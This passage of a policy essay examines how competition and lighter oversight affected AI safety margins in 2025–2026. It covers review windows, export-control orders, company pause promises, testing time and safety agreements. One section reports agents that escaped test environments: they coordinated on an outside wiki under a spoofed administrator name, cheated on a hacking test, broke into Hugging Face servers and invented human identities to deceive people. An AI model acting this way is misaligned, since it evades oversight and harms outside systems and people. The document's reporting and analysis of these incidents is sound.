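Press reports generally described the 30 days as ending at public release, but the actual wording gives the government more time. If the partners then had the model for four weeks before its public release, officials would have had it for about eight.

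Besides the shorter window, the lobbying firm BGR (2026) found only one notable change, in how officials would consult the Commerce Department. It also reported that some in the industry had wanted a 14-day window. BGR's Sean Cooksey thought Sacks had won the delay but lost overall, because "practically the same document" still became policy.

Was the difference between 90 days and 30 worth fighting over? One of the president's science and technology advisers, quoted by Tech Policy Press, had predicted that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities "within the next six months". Taking that as the size of the American lead, the three proposals compare like this:

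| Review window | Working days, roughly | Share of a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days (draft) | 64 | 49% |
| 30 days (signed) | 21 | 16% |
| 14 days (some in industry) | 10 | 8% |

A company that believed it had a six-month lead could reasonably object to the first row. The last column overstates the loss, because a developer can run its own tests and keep training its next model during the review. Under the EU's voluntary code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most safety tests. Thirty calendar days just about allows for that, and 14 would have allowed half of it. The signed window is much shorter than the drafted one but still long enough for serious testing, if a company takes part and hands over the model for the full period.

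The order eased oversight compared with the draft, removing up to 60 days of review. But when Trump signed it, the government had only separate agreements with individual companies, so the order also added a general process. PPC Land describes it as a narrower, voluntary version of the requirement he had abolished 17 months earlier.

Even so, this is the best American evidence that fear of losing a lead can weaken a safety measure. Trump gave that reason himself, and the number fell by two-thirds within two weeks. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, considered another objection more revealing, which was that a voluntary review would turn into a licensing system. According to Tech Policy Press, Sacks kept worrying about this even after officials had rewritten the draft to forbid mandatory licensing. The signed order contains a similar clause, but the events of the next few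 weeks suggest that he had a point.

### The forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable was a version of Mythos with more safeguards, meant for general use. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours.

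Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains the likely legal basis for restricting access to an AI model. American export controls cover technology as well as goods, and showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, with immediate effect and no public consultation. It had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China but had never before restricted access to an AI model. But people who use a model over the internet never receive the model itself, so it is far from clear that anything has been exported.

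Sacks and Anthropic also dispute the facts. Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards and use it as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had found only a few minor flaws, which were already known and which other companies' public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

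Anthropic had a commercial reason to play the problem down. But the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, which is odd if the abilities were the concern. The two sides had also been in dispute since February, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. All this makes it hard to tell how much of the decision was about safety.

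The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its future frontier models before release. The company also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious safeguard failures are.

By then OpenAI had also changed its plan to launch GPT-5.6 openly on 26 June. At the government's request, it began with a small group of partners instead. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE (2026), a risk consultancy. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had given the go-ahead for a broad launch.

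Adam Conner argues that the Trump administration now licenses AI models in practice. He makes the case in Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, an October article for Lawfare, and at more length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. No single step amounts to a licence, he says, but the government now decides what standard a model must meet, who may have it early and when the public gets it. Officials reportedly finished the "voluntary framework" in early August but did not publish it. In October, outsiders still did not know which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether a company could share a model with a foreign government.

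Conner works for a liberal think tank that usually opposes Trump, but people with other politics had similar worries. On the day of the signing, Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute warned that the government could use the NSA director's discretion to "weaponize" the policy against companies such as Anthropic.

The GPT-5.6 launch is the stronger evidence for Conner's description. The Anthropic case could have been a one-off, born of a feud. OpenAI had no such feud and received no legal order, yet it gave up an open launch because officials asked, two weeks after watching them shut down a rival's product. (It might have agreed anyway.)

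This goes against the first link in the chain. The administration that talked most about light oversight ended up with more control over releases than Biden's order had given the government, partly because of international rivalry. A government that treats models as strategic assets may want companies to build them quickly and also want to decide who can use them. American officials reportedly opposed sharing Mythos with foreign governments because they wanted the United States to stay dominant, and PPC Land says the European Commission needed their permission for access.

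More control does not necessarily mean larger safety margins, however. A bank can look up its capital requirement and raise money to meet it, but a developer cannot work out how much testing would be enough when the framework is unpublished and an order could arrive at any time. The order to Anthropic may even have hindered safety work for a while, since Rozenshtein notes that excluding foreign staff could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

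### The EU's postponement

The EU has postponed the heaviest duties in its AI Act, which fall on "high-risk" systems such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Most of these duties will now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices will apply from August 2028 instead of August 2027. The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, and negotiators agreed on the new deadlines in May 2026.

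The Commission's main official reason for waiting was that the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late. That reason would apply even if Europe had no rivals, because a company cannot easily meet a requirement that nobody has yet spelled out.

Concern about competition had helped lead to the Omnibus, though. In a 2024 report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi warned that the EU was losing the innovation race to the United States and China, particularly in AI. He suggested pausing the AI Act until the dangers were clearer. In January 2025 the Commission adopted a plan based on his recommendations. Large technology companies lobbied for the Omnibus, and more than 120 civil society groups signed a letter against it.

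The evidence that Europe followed America on AI is weaker than the evidence that governments followed one another in banking. The Heinrich Böll Foundation notes that the Commission made its proposal in the same week that a draft of Trump's order against state laws leaked. But the two governments may have acted for separate reasons, and EU officials deny that any foreign country influenced them. The Commission made an admission about foreign rivals when it postponed its bank trading rules, but it has made no similar admission about AI.

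The delay also has little to do with frontier safety. It mostly postpones protection for job applicants, borrowers and others affected by decisions that AI systems help make. The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026.

### Britain's "pro-innovation" approach

Britain has been advertising itself to AI companies since at least January 2018, when the prime minister, Theresa May, told the Davos summit she was determined to make it "the place to come and set up". In 2021, after Britain had left the EU, the technology secretary, Oliver Dowden, spoke of "a fresh opportunity to set the global path for digital regulation" and called the government's plan pro-innovation. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes what this meant in practice.

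By 2022 UK ministers had asked existing regulators to take a light-touch approach to AI in their own fields and to focus on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks". Nobody regulated the development of the models. After ChatGPT appeared late that year, the government set up an AI Safety Institute to monitor the risks and held the first international summit on AI safety, but it still did not regulate the development of frontier models. The Labour government that took office in 2024 promised to do so but had not by mid-2025.

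Britain put off writing rules on frontier AI, so it had none to loosen. This makes the effect of competition harder to see than in the American case, where a number in a draft changed. A wish to attract companies may have contributed to the delay, but so did a sincere belief that the danger was remote. In 2018 a House of Lords committee judged that AI's real risks were "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines.

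Britain's oversight of frontier AI is nearly the opposite of its light-touch bank oversight before 2008, which had detailed international capital rules and very few supervisors. Britain has almost no rules for frontier AI, but it has specialists who test models. The institute was among the organisations that together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch, though it depends on companies' cooperation. Ritchie and colleagues recommend a "flexible, principles-based regulator" for the most advanced AI development. The FSA also described itself as principles-based, so much would depend on how many people the new regulator employed and how readily it used its powers.

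No government in these cases defended its own leniency mainly by pointing to another's. British ministers contrasted their approach with the EU's stricter one. Trump and Draghi talked about how fast their rivals were advancing and said very little about how lightly those rivals regulated. When American bankers complained about Japan in the 1980s, they could point to a capital ratio. AI has no such figure for governments to match, and a rival's progress is a less definite target, because a government can feel behind however light its own rules already are.

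### Does lighter oversight bring the promised benefits?

Supporters of lighter AI rules promise a lasting technological lead, faster innovation and greater national security. Abiri argues that lighter rules deliver none of these.

He cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If a lead disappears that quickly, giving up safety rules to extend it by a few months is not worthwhile. ITIF, a Washington think tank, draws the opposite conclusion in *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China*, treating the shrinking lead as a reason to remove every avoidable burden. It cites a finding that Chinese language models went from 3% of the global market to 13% in the two months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model.

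Abiri's figures come from a report published in early 2025, so they mostly describe a period when Biden's order was still in force. They show that American companies did not keep a large lead under mild regulation, but they do not show whether those companies would have kept one without it.

Abiri's security argument is stronger. He says regulatory relief leaves a country more exposed to cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, then to biological weapons, and eventually to AI that nobody can control. The case of Mythos, an American model, supports the first part. It alarmed American officials because of what it could do to the country's software, and an administration hostile to regulation responded by creating a review. The presidential adviser who expected Chinese models to catch up within six months concluded instead that the country should strengthen its computer systems and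 leave its companies alone. But a review before release can give defenders some of the time they need to repair software before attackers get the same tools.

#### What compliance costs

ITIF reports that Meta spent 590,000 engineering hours complying with the EU's Digital Markets Act, equivalent to 355 engineers working for a year. That is a real burden, though only about half of one per cent of Meta's staff at the time. ITIF also reports that EU authorities took $6.7 billion from American technology companies in 2024, and that American firms have paid 83% of all fines under the EU's privacy law while supplying only 10% of the EU's imports of information and communications services.

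Comparing fines with imports is not very informative, because fines depend on how much personal data a company held and what it did with it. A larger problem is that these figures concern competition and privacy law, so they don't show what it costs to test a frontier model for a few weeks or publish a safety framework. A company might well find the safety rules cheap and the competition rules expensive, and relief from the safety rules would then save it little.

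Abiri's evidence on innovation has a similar gap. He relies on research on environmental regulation, including a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato that found generally small effects on competitiveness. Neither side has good measurements of what AI safety rules cost.

Evidence from both sides suggests that uncertainty may matter more than the rules themselves. ITIF says Microsoft delayed its AI assistant in Europe because it was unsure how to comply with the Digital Markets Act. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the American government's unpredictable interventions had some in the industry "yearning for a return to Biden-style regulation". Bove thought the risk that officials might switch off Anthropic's models again could hinder the company's plans to go public. This evidence, from an industry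 that had bet heavily on having few rules, gives some support to Abiri's claim that clear rules reduce uncertainty.

#### Where AI companies locate

Capital, computing power and skilled researchers probably explain where the leading AI companies are based better than light regulation does. The financial executives McKinsey surveyed for New York also ranked skilled workers first. If strict rules drove AI companies away, Britain should have gained from being more permissive than the EU. It has DeepMind, but its founders started it in London in 2010, years before any government had an AI policy to advertise, and Google bought it in 2014. The three companies with a clear lead in frontier models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are all part of the American industry, and they were prominent there before and after Trump revoked Biden's order.

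Companies do threaten to leave. In May 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not live with the AI Act. OpenAI was still dealing with the European Commission in May 2026, when the Commission gained access to its GPT-5.5-Cyber model. One unfulfilled threat proves little about other companies, but it fits the model by Cañón Salazar and colleagues, in which a regulator cannot tell who is bluffing.

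An AI company would gain little by moving to a country with lighter rules, because the AI Act applies to models sold in the EU wherever the developer has its offices. Countrywide escaped its regulator by changing its charter, and a bank that does this keeps its customers. An AI company can avoid the AI Act only by withholding its product from European customers and losing their business. Export controls could have a bigger effect on where companies locate. Rozenshtein warns that restricting what foreign employees may see would make it very difficult for American frontier companies to recruit the talent they depend on.

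### Rules as a strategic tool

Neither companies nor governments always want the lightest rules. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) treats both as strategic players. Governments use AI, privacy and intellectual property rules to promote their national interests, and companies try to influence the rules, sometimes to the point of capturing them. Both have to balance two risks. Companies will exploit differences between countries' rules if business can move. But if each country closes its market to prevent this, companies face a patchwork of markets that is expensive to serve.

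Trump's campaign against state laws fits this well. A single "minimally burdensome" national standard would spare companies from complying with a patchwork of state laws, and from worrying about stricter states. In May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the three leading companies, supported the voluntary review, while the heads of xAI and Meta lobbied against it. Anthropic and OpenAI may have been more worried about the danger. A company that already tests its models thoroughly also loses less from a review than a rival that does not, and it gains an official endorsement. Craig McDonogh, a consultant quoted by PPC Land, pointed out that a company that does little testing could decline to take part without consequences.

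Lancieri and his co-authors expect some countries with similar interests to form clubs with common rules, and others to move towards isolation because the stakes are high and their interests conflict. The dealings over Mythos in the spring of 2026 showed signs of both. The Commission spoke of a "shared challenge" and of working with like-minded partners, but it still had to ask Washington before it could examine the model.

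## What AI companies did with their safety margins

Anthropic and OpenAI supported a government review of their most capable models in May 2026. By then both companies, along with Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened earlier promises to stop work on a model they could not make safe, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). A company can also reduce its safety margins by testing for fewer days, giving safety work fewer people and processors, or not monitoring its experiments. There is evidence that companies have done most of these in recent years. But OpenAI twice stopped training its best models in the second half of 2026.

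### Testing time

AI companies rarely publish how long their testers had with a model, so most of the figures come from testers and employees who talked to journalists. The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. One of them said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. Employees told The Washington Post that in May 2024 OpenAI compressed its tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date. The Financial Times also found that by April 2025 some testers of OpenAI's o3 model had less than a week.

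OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it. This is a fair point, because a computer can put the same thousand questions to every new model overnight. Automation probably helps less with dangers that nobody has written a question for, and the dangers that took two months to find in GPT-4 may have been of that kind. The o3 figure covers only some of the testers, so it would be wrong to say that testing shrank from 26 weeks to one. But a week is a quarter of the time that the EU's voluntary code treats as appropriate for most risks.

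Some safety reports also came late or not at all. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without one, saying it was not a frontier model, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). When a report comes late, people use the model before outsiders can check the tests, although the delay does not show that the tests themselves were late or poor.

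### Promises to stop

Anthropic's first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, committed the company to pause training if a model became too capable for the safeguards in place. It allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was close. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception. If another leading developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because doing so would then add little to the total risk. If it did so, it would also have to acknowledge how dangerous AI had become and press the US government to act.

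In February 2026 the third version dropped the unilateral promise to pause. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that such promises made little sense for one company while its competitors raced ahead. In a later exchange with a critic, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026).

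In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework under which it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has actually changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully raise the risk of severe harm. Under Google DeepMind's vaguer framework from February 2025, whether the company followed its own protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

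A company that writes such a clause may never use it. But the clauses are directly relevant to the third link in the chain, because three leading companies wrote in advance that they might lower their standards if a rival did.

The argument that a second unsafe model adds little danger is sound for some dangers but weak for others. A terrorist who wants help with a weapon needs only one model that will provide it, so if a rival's model already does, another adds almost nothing. But each model that escapes its developer's control is a separate danger. If two such models each have an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 19%, so the second adds 9 percentage points, nearly as much as the first.

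The experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute called the retreat from these promises a "moving goalpost". But the same frameworks broadened in other ways. Google DeepMind's now covers models used inside the company, as well as misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's commits the company to third-party audits.

Companies have also started to write separate documents to address legal requirements. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets new requirements in California and the EU. OpenAI says its risk procedures apply to models it has released and only "in some cases" to models in internal use. Nathan Calvin, the critic whom Amodei was answering, complained that Anthropic had written the first such document and that it contained nothing binding on internal use. This gap proved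 important because the worst incidents of 2026 involved models that companies were testing internally.

### Staff, money and computing power

No AI company regularly publishes how much of its staff, spending or computing power goes to safety, so outsiders cannot tell whether those shares have risen or fallen. The figures that occasionally appear are hard to compare. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team was to use it over four years to work on controlling AI that is smarter than people. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, and former members and others told Fortune that year that it had never received anything close to 20%.

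In August 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its new monitoring system used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. If those models used, for example, 30% of all OpenAI's computing power, the monitoring would use another 6%. OpenAI did not publish the actual share, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

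The Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team. Gan modeled a race between companies by assuming that each spends 5% of its computing power on safety research, but no company has published the share it actually spends.

### Agents that left their test environments

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Developers test agents in sealed-off computer environments, and several of these environments failed in 2026.

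In May, OpenAI agents got onto the internet and began using an old German-language wiki as a message board to solve their tasks together. Moody (2026) recounts in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* that from 26 May some of the edits appeared under a copy of an administrator's username, with one letter swapped for an almost identical Cyrillic one. OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before it became public in September.

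In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents used one of OpenAI's file-sharing services to coordinate, first to cheat on the test and then to plan the attack. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one machine, and accessed passwords and some internal data, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

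Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during tests. The British government's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) found that agents in one of its security tests had invented human identities to deceive people. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), models that left the test area during hacking tests generally did so as a way to cheat.

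#### The warnings at OpenAI

On 29 September 2026 The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the break-ins, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the article, which Business Standard reprinted as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said the company added no safeguards.

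OpenAI answered that it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported problems. A spokesman, Drew Pusateri, added that the company realised it had to improve its security faster and that it had already slowed some development, according to Yang Liang's report for DoNews (2026).

This case comes closer than anything else on record about AI companies to showing that a thinner safety margin caused harm, the fourth link in the chain. The reporters saw the emails, so the evidence for the exchange is not only the memory of two unhappy employees. OpenAI's own documents support part of the account. In August the company said that its monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools, and that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

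OpenAI may also have lacked some of the safeguards it had promised. It classed GPT-5.6, its newest public model in July, as a "High" hacking risk. Under its framework, that rating should have brought tighter security and safeguards against the model misbehaving during heavy internal use. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they thought some of these safeguards were missing.

It is less certain that the monitoring the two employees wanted would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. Some of the failures would probably have happened without any race, because nobody had much experience containing models that could hack this well. The British institute had no product to release or rival to beat, and agents still misbehaved in its tests.

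### What outside reviewers found

In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR assessed the danger from agents used inside AI companies and published the results as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). None of the four companies had accepted this much outside scrutiny a few years earlier.

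In August Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), which judged that catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was unlikely as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed it for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* and agreed on balance. But they attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than it looked.

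A margin that depends on what models cannot yet do gets thinner with every more capable model, even if the company changes nothing.

The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as fairly lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage, but did neither.

METR had much more access for its next review, in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that can speed up AI research. Anthropic had updated this threshold since its previous risk report. Companies may have good reasons to update their thresholds, but doing so makes successive reports hard to compare.

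In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". Rivalry therefore limited what the public could learn about Anthropic's safety margin.

Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026) reported that since October, six METR staff have had almost the same access to Anthropic's systems as the company's own risk team. Amodei has compared such embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few people, has close social ties to AI companies, and can act only in ways that Anthropic can revoke. The FSA had no more people supervising HSBC than METR has at Anthropic, but unlike METR, it had legal powers over the company it oversaw.

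#### Safety grades

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, has graded companies since 2024. For the July 2026 edition, it collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators, from published material and a survey of the companies. Seven experts graded each of nine companies in six areas, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the grades. It keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed.

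The overall scores run from 0 to about 4. The latest are those reported in eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), and the December 2025 ones belong to the edition that Cumming (2025) announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*:

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
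| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |

These scores rose in the second half of 2025 and then fell by at most 0.07, although in the latest edition the experts criticised all three companies for weakening their promises to pause. One explanation for the small drop is that the total combines very different things. In July 2026 Anthropic got a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for "existential safety", its preparation for AI that could threaten humanity, according to the institute's two-page summary. A company can therefore make up for a weaker promise by publishing more about it. The institute has also changed its indicators and added companies between editions, so small changes in the scores mean little.

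### Companies that slowed down or gave something up

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet. It restored this work piece by piece under tighter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. In this kind of training, a model learns from rewards for succeeding at tasks. In mid-August, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. The company said these measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

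The new monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and testing in which its more capable models use tools. It works as follows:

1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators.
2. The system aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying.
3. For the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the work.

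A serious problem should last about an hour after the system detects it. OpenAI had missed signs for weeks before the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI had another reason for caution. On 7 August it had decided that Astra, its next model, might have reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking risk in its framework. A month later it was rolling Astra out, even though its researchers had warned that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor.

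On 20 September OpenAI again stopped training and testing its most capable models, this time because a research model had gained limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, November 2026). It also decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026). Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. The Future of Life Institute had publicly recommended in July that OpenAI assess internal risks before broad internal use.

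The two pauses lasted about 25 days in all, nearly as long as the 30-day government review that some in the industry had wanted to cut to 14 days. OpenAI could evidently accept a delay of that length once it thought the danger was real, although it paused only after its models had attacked another company.

Anthropic first responded that its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary, as Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By late September it too had reported slowing its reinforcement learning to improve safety, according to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Anthropic's models had also hacked outside systems, which gave it reasons of its own to slow down, so its slowdown isn't clear evidence of a race to the top.

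Amodei argues that the costly decisions Anthropic has made for safety far outweigh the decisions its critics complain about. His examples include delaying its Mythos model and blocking requests that might help someone make a biological weapon. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were costly, but thinks circumstances forced Anthropic to make several of them.

Before training Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

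That is a real sacrifice by a company trying to catch up with American rivals, but considerable danger remains. Moonshot made the model's weights public in November, so anyone can now download it, run it without Moonshot's monitoring and train it further, perhaps on the material that Moonshot took out.

### Did margins thin before or after oversight relief?

If lighter oversight caused AI companies to reduce their safety margins, they should have reduced them after the oversight was loosened. For American companies, the main federal loosening came in January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

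| When | What changed at the company | Federal oversight at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Before late 2022 | OpenAI staff raise concerns about security | No federal AI safety order |
| May 2024 | OpenAI tests GPT-4o in a week and breaks up the team it had promised 20% of its computing power | Biden's order in force |
| October 2024 | Anthropic widens its exception for reckless rivals | Biden's order in force |
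| April 2025 | OpenAI adds its clause about rivals, and some o3 testers get less than a week | Three months after Trump revoked the order |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its unilateral promise to pause | Two months after Trump's order against state AI laws |
| August to November 2026 | OpenAI pauses training twice and tightens containment | Reviews voluntary in law, but officials had forced the withdrawal of two models and limited the launch of another |

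The first row is based on AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), for which Reuters interviewed five people familiar with OpenAI. If they are right, OpenAI's security was already weak before the release of ChatGPT, which is usually taken as the start of the current race.

The timing counts against the simplest version of the claim, that companies cut their safety margins because Biden's order was revoked. While the order was still in force, testing had already shrunk to a week, and Anthropic had already given itself permission to lower its safeguards if a rival did. The order also set no minimum length for tests, so revoking it removed no requirement to test for longer.

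Lighter oversight may have had a less direct effect. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it complained that governments had acted slowly and that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. A company can more easily keep a promise to pause alone if it expects a common rule to bind its rivals soon. By early 2026 the federal government was trying to block state rules and had offered no replacement, so Anthropic had less reason to expect such a rule. This explanation suits Anthropic because it puts part of the blame on others, but the timing fits.

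There is more direct evidence for commercial rivalry as an explanation. The executives who answered OpenAI's worried employees wanted to release on time, and competition is the stated reason for the clauses about rivals. Joshua Saxe, of the security company Abundant Security, told the Times that OpenAI's security was what one would expect from a fast-growing laboratory more focused on beating competitors than on protecting its systems. But the effects of rivalry and lighter oversight are hard to separate completely, because a binding rule on testing time would have removed much of the advantage of rushing.

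A company's safety margin can also shrink without anyone deciding to cut it. A test environment that safely contained the models of 2025 may not contain one that can find unknown weaknesses in software. In August 2026 OpenAI was almost certainly spending more on containment than a year earlier, but it may still have been less protected.

Better disclosure makes the trend look worse than it is. Much of the evidence on the incidents exists because companies published reports or let outsiders investigate. OpenAI published 37 pages on the Hugging Face attack, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published another 91 (Fortune, 2026). A company that disclosed nothing would appear to have had a safer year. The delay over the German wiki suggests that other incidents from earlier years may never have come to light.

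Comparing companies partly tests how much federal policy affected their safety margins. The policy was the same for every American developer, so if it had been the main influence, their margins should have moved together. In the July 2026 safety grades, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Mistral, which is based in the EU and subject to its AI Act, came last. National rules were also a poor predictor of which banks did badly in 2008, and managers seem to have mattered a great deal in both cases. But the grades are a rough measure, and the EU only gained the power to enforce its rules on the most capable models after the experts had finished grading.

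#### Why banks are easier to compare

Agarwal and colleagues could compare thousands of banks that had not chosen their examiners, but only a handful of companies develop frontier models. Those companies all faced the same elections, incidents and jump in hacking ability within a few months of one another, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. Cotra points out that nobody has settled how to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims that an outsider could prove wrong.

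The same amount of testing also protects less as models become more capable. Suppose a new model can do twice as many dangerous things as the last one, and testers need a day to check each. A company that still tests for 20 days covers half the share it covered before, even though it records the same amount of testing.

The FSA could recalculate RBS's capital ratio years later because the bank had kept accounts in pounds. To reconstruct an AI company's safety margin, investigators would need to know how many days each group of testers had, what access they had to the model, how much computing power they used and which runs were unmonitored. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI itself was not monitoring every run.

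## Agreements and laws that set common AI safety requirements

Six companies signed a safety agreement at the White House on 29 September 2026, the same day the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed warnings from their own staff. The agreement is one of several attempts since 2024 to set a common minimum standard for AI, as Basel I did for banks.

Whether such a standard protects safety margins depends on whom it binds, how high it is, who checks, what a breach costs and whether it limits speed. Speed matters separately because a company can pass every audit and still race. The main agreements and laws compare like this:

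| | Whom it binds | Minimum | Who checks | Cost of a breach | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | 20 companies, voluntarily | A published safety framework with danger thresholds | No regulator | None | Only above thresholds that each company sets |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Large frontier developers | A published framework that the company must follow | The state's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | None |
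| EU AI Act (enforceable for these models since August 2026) | Providers of the most capable models sold in the EU | Risk assessment and safeguards | The European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or restricted sales | None directly |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | 6 companies, voluntarily | Four layers of control and audit | An auditor the company hires | None | None |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | 6 countries and 10 companies, voluntarily | Outside testing "where appropriate" and alerts about serious incidents | No regulator | None | None |

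### The White House Accord

The signers of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The four layers, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes them, are:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including any dangerous skill in hacking, biology or chemistry, and that keep it from breaking into computer systems.
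2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board, which receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

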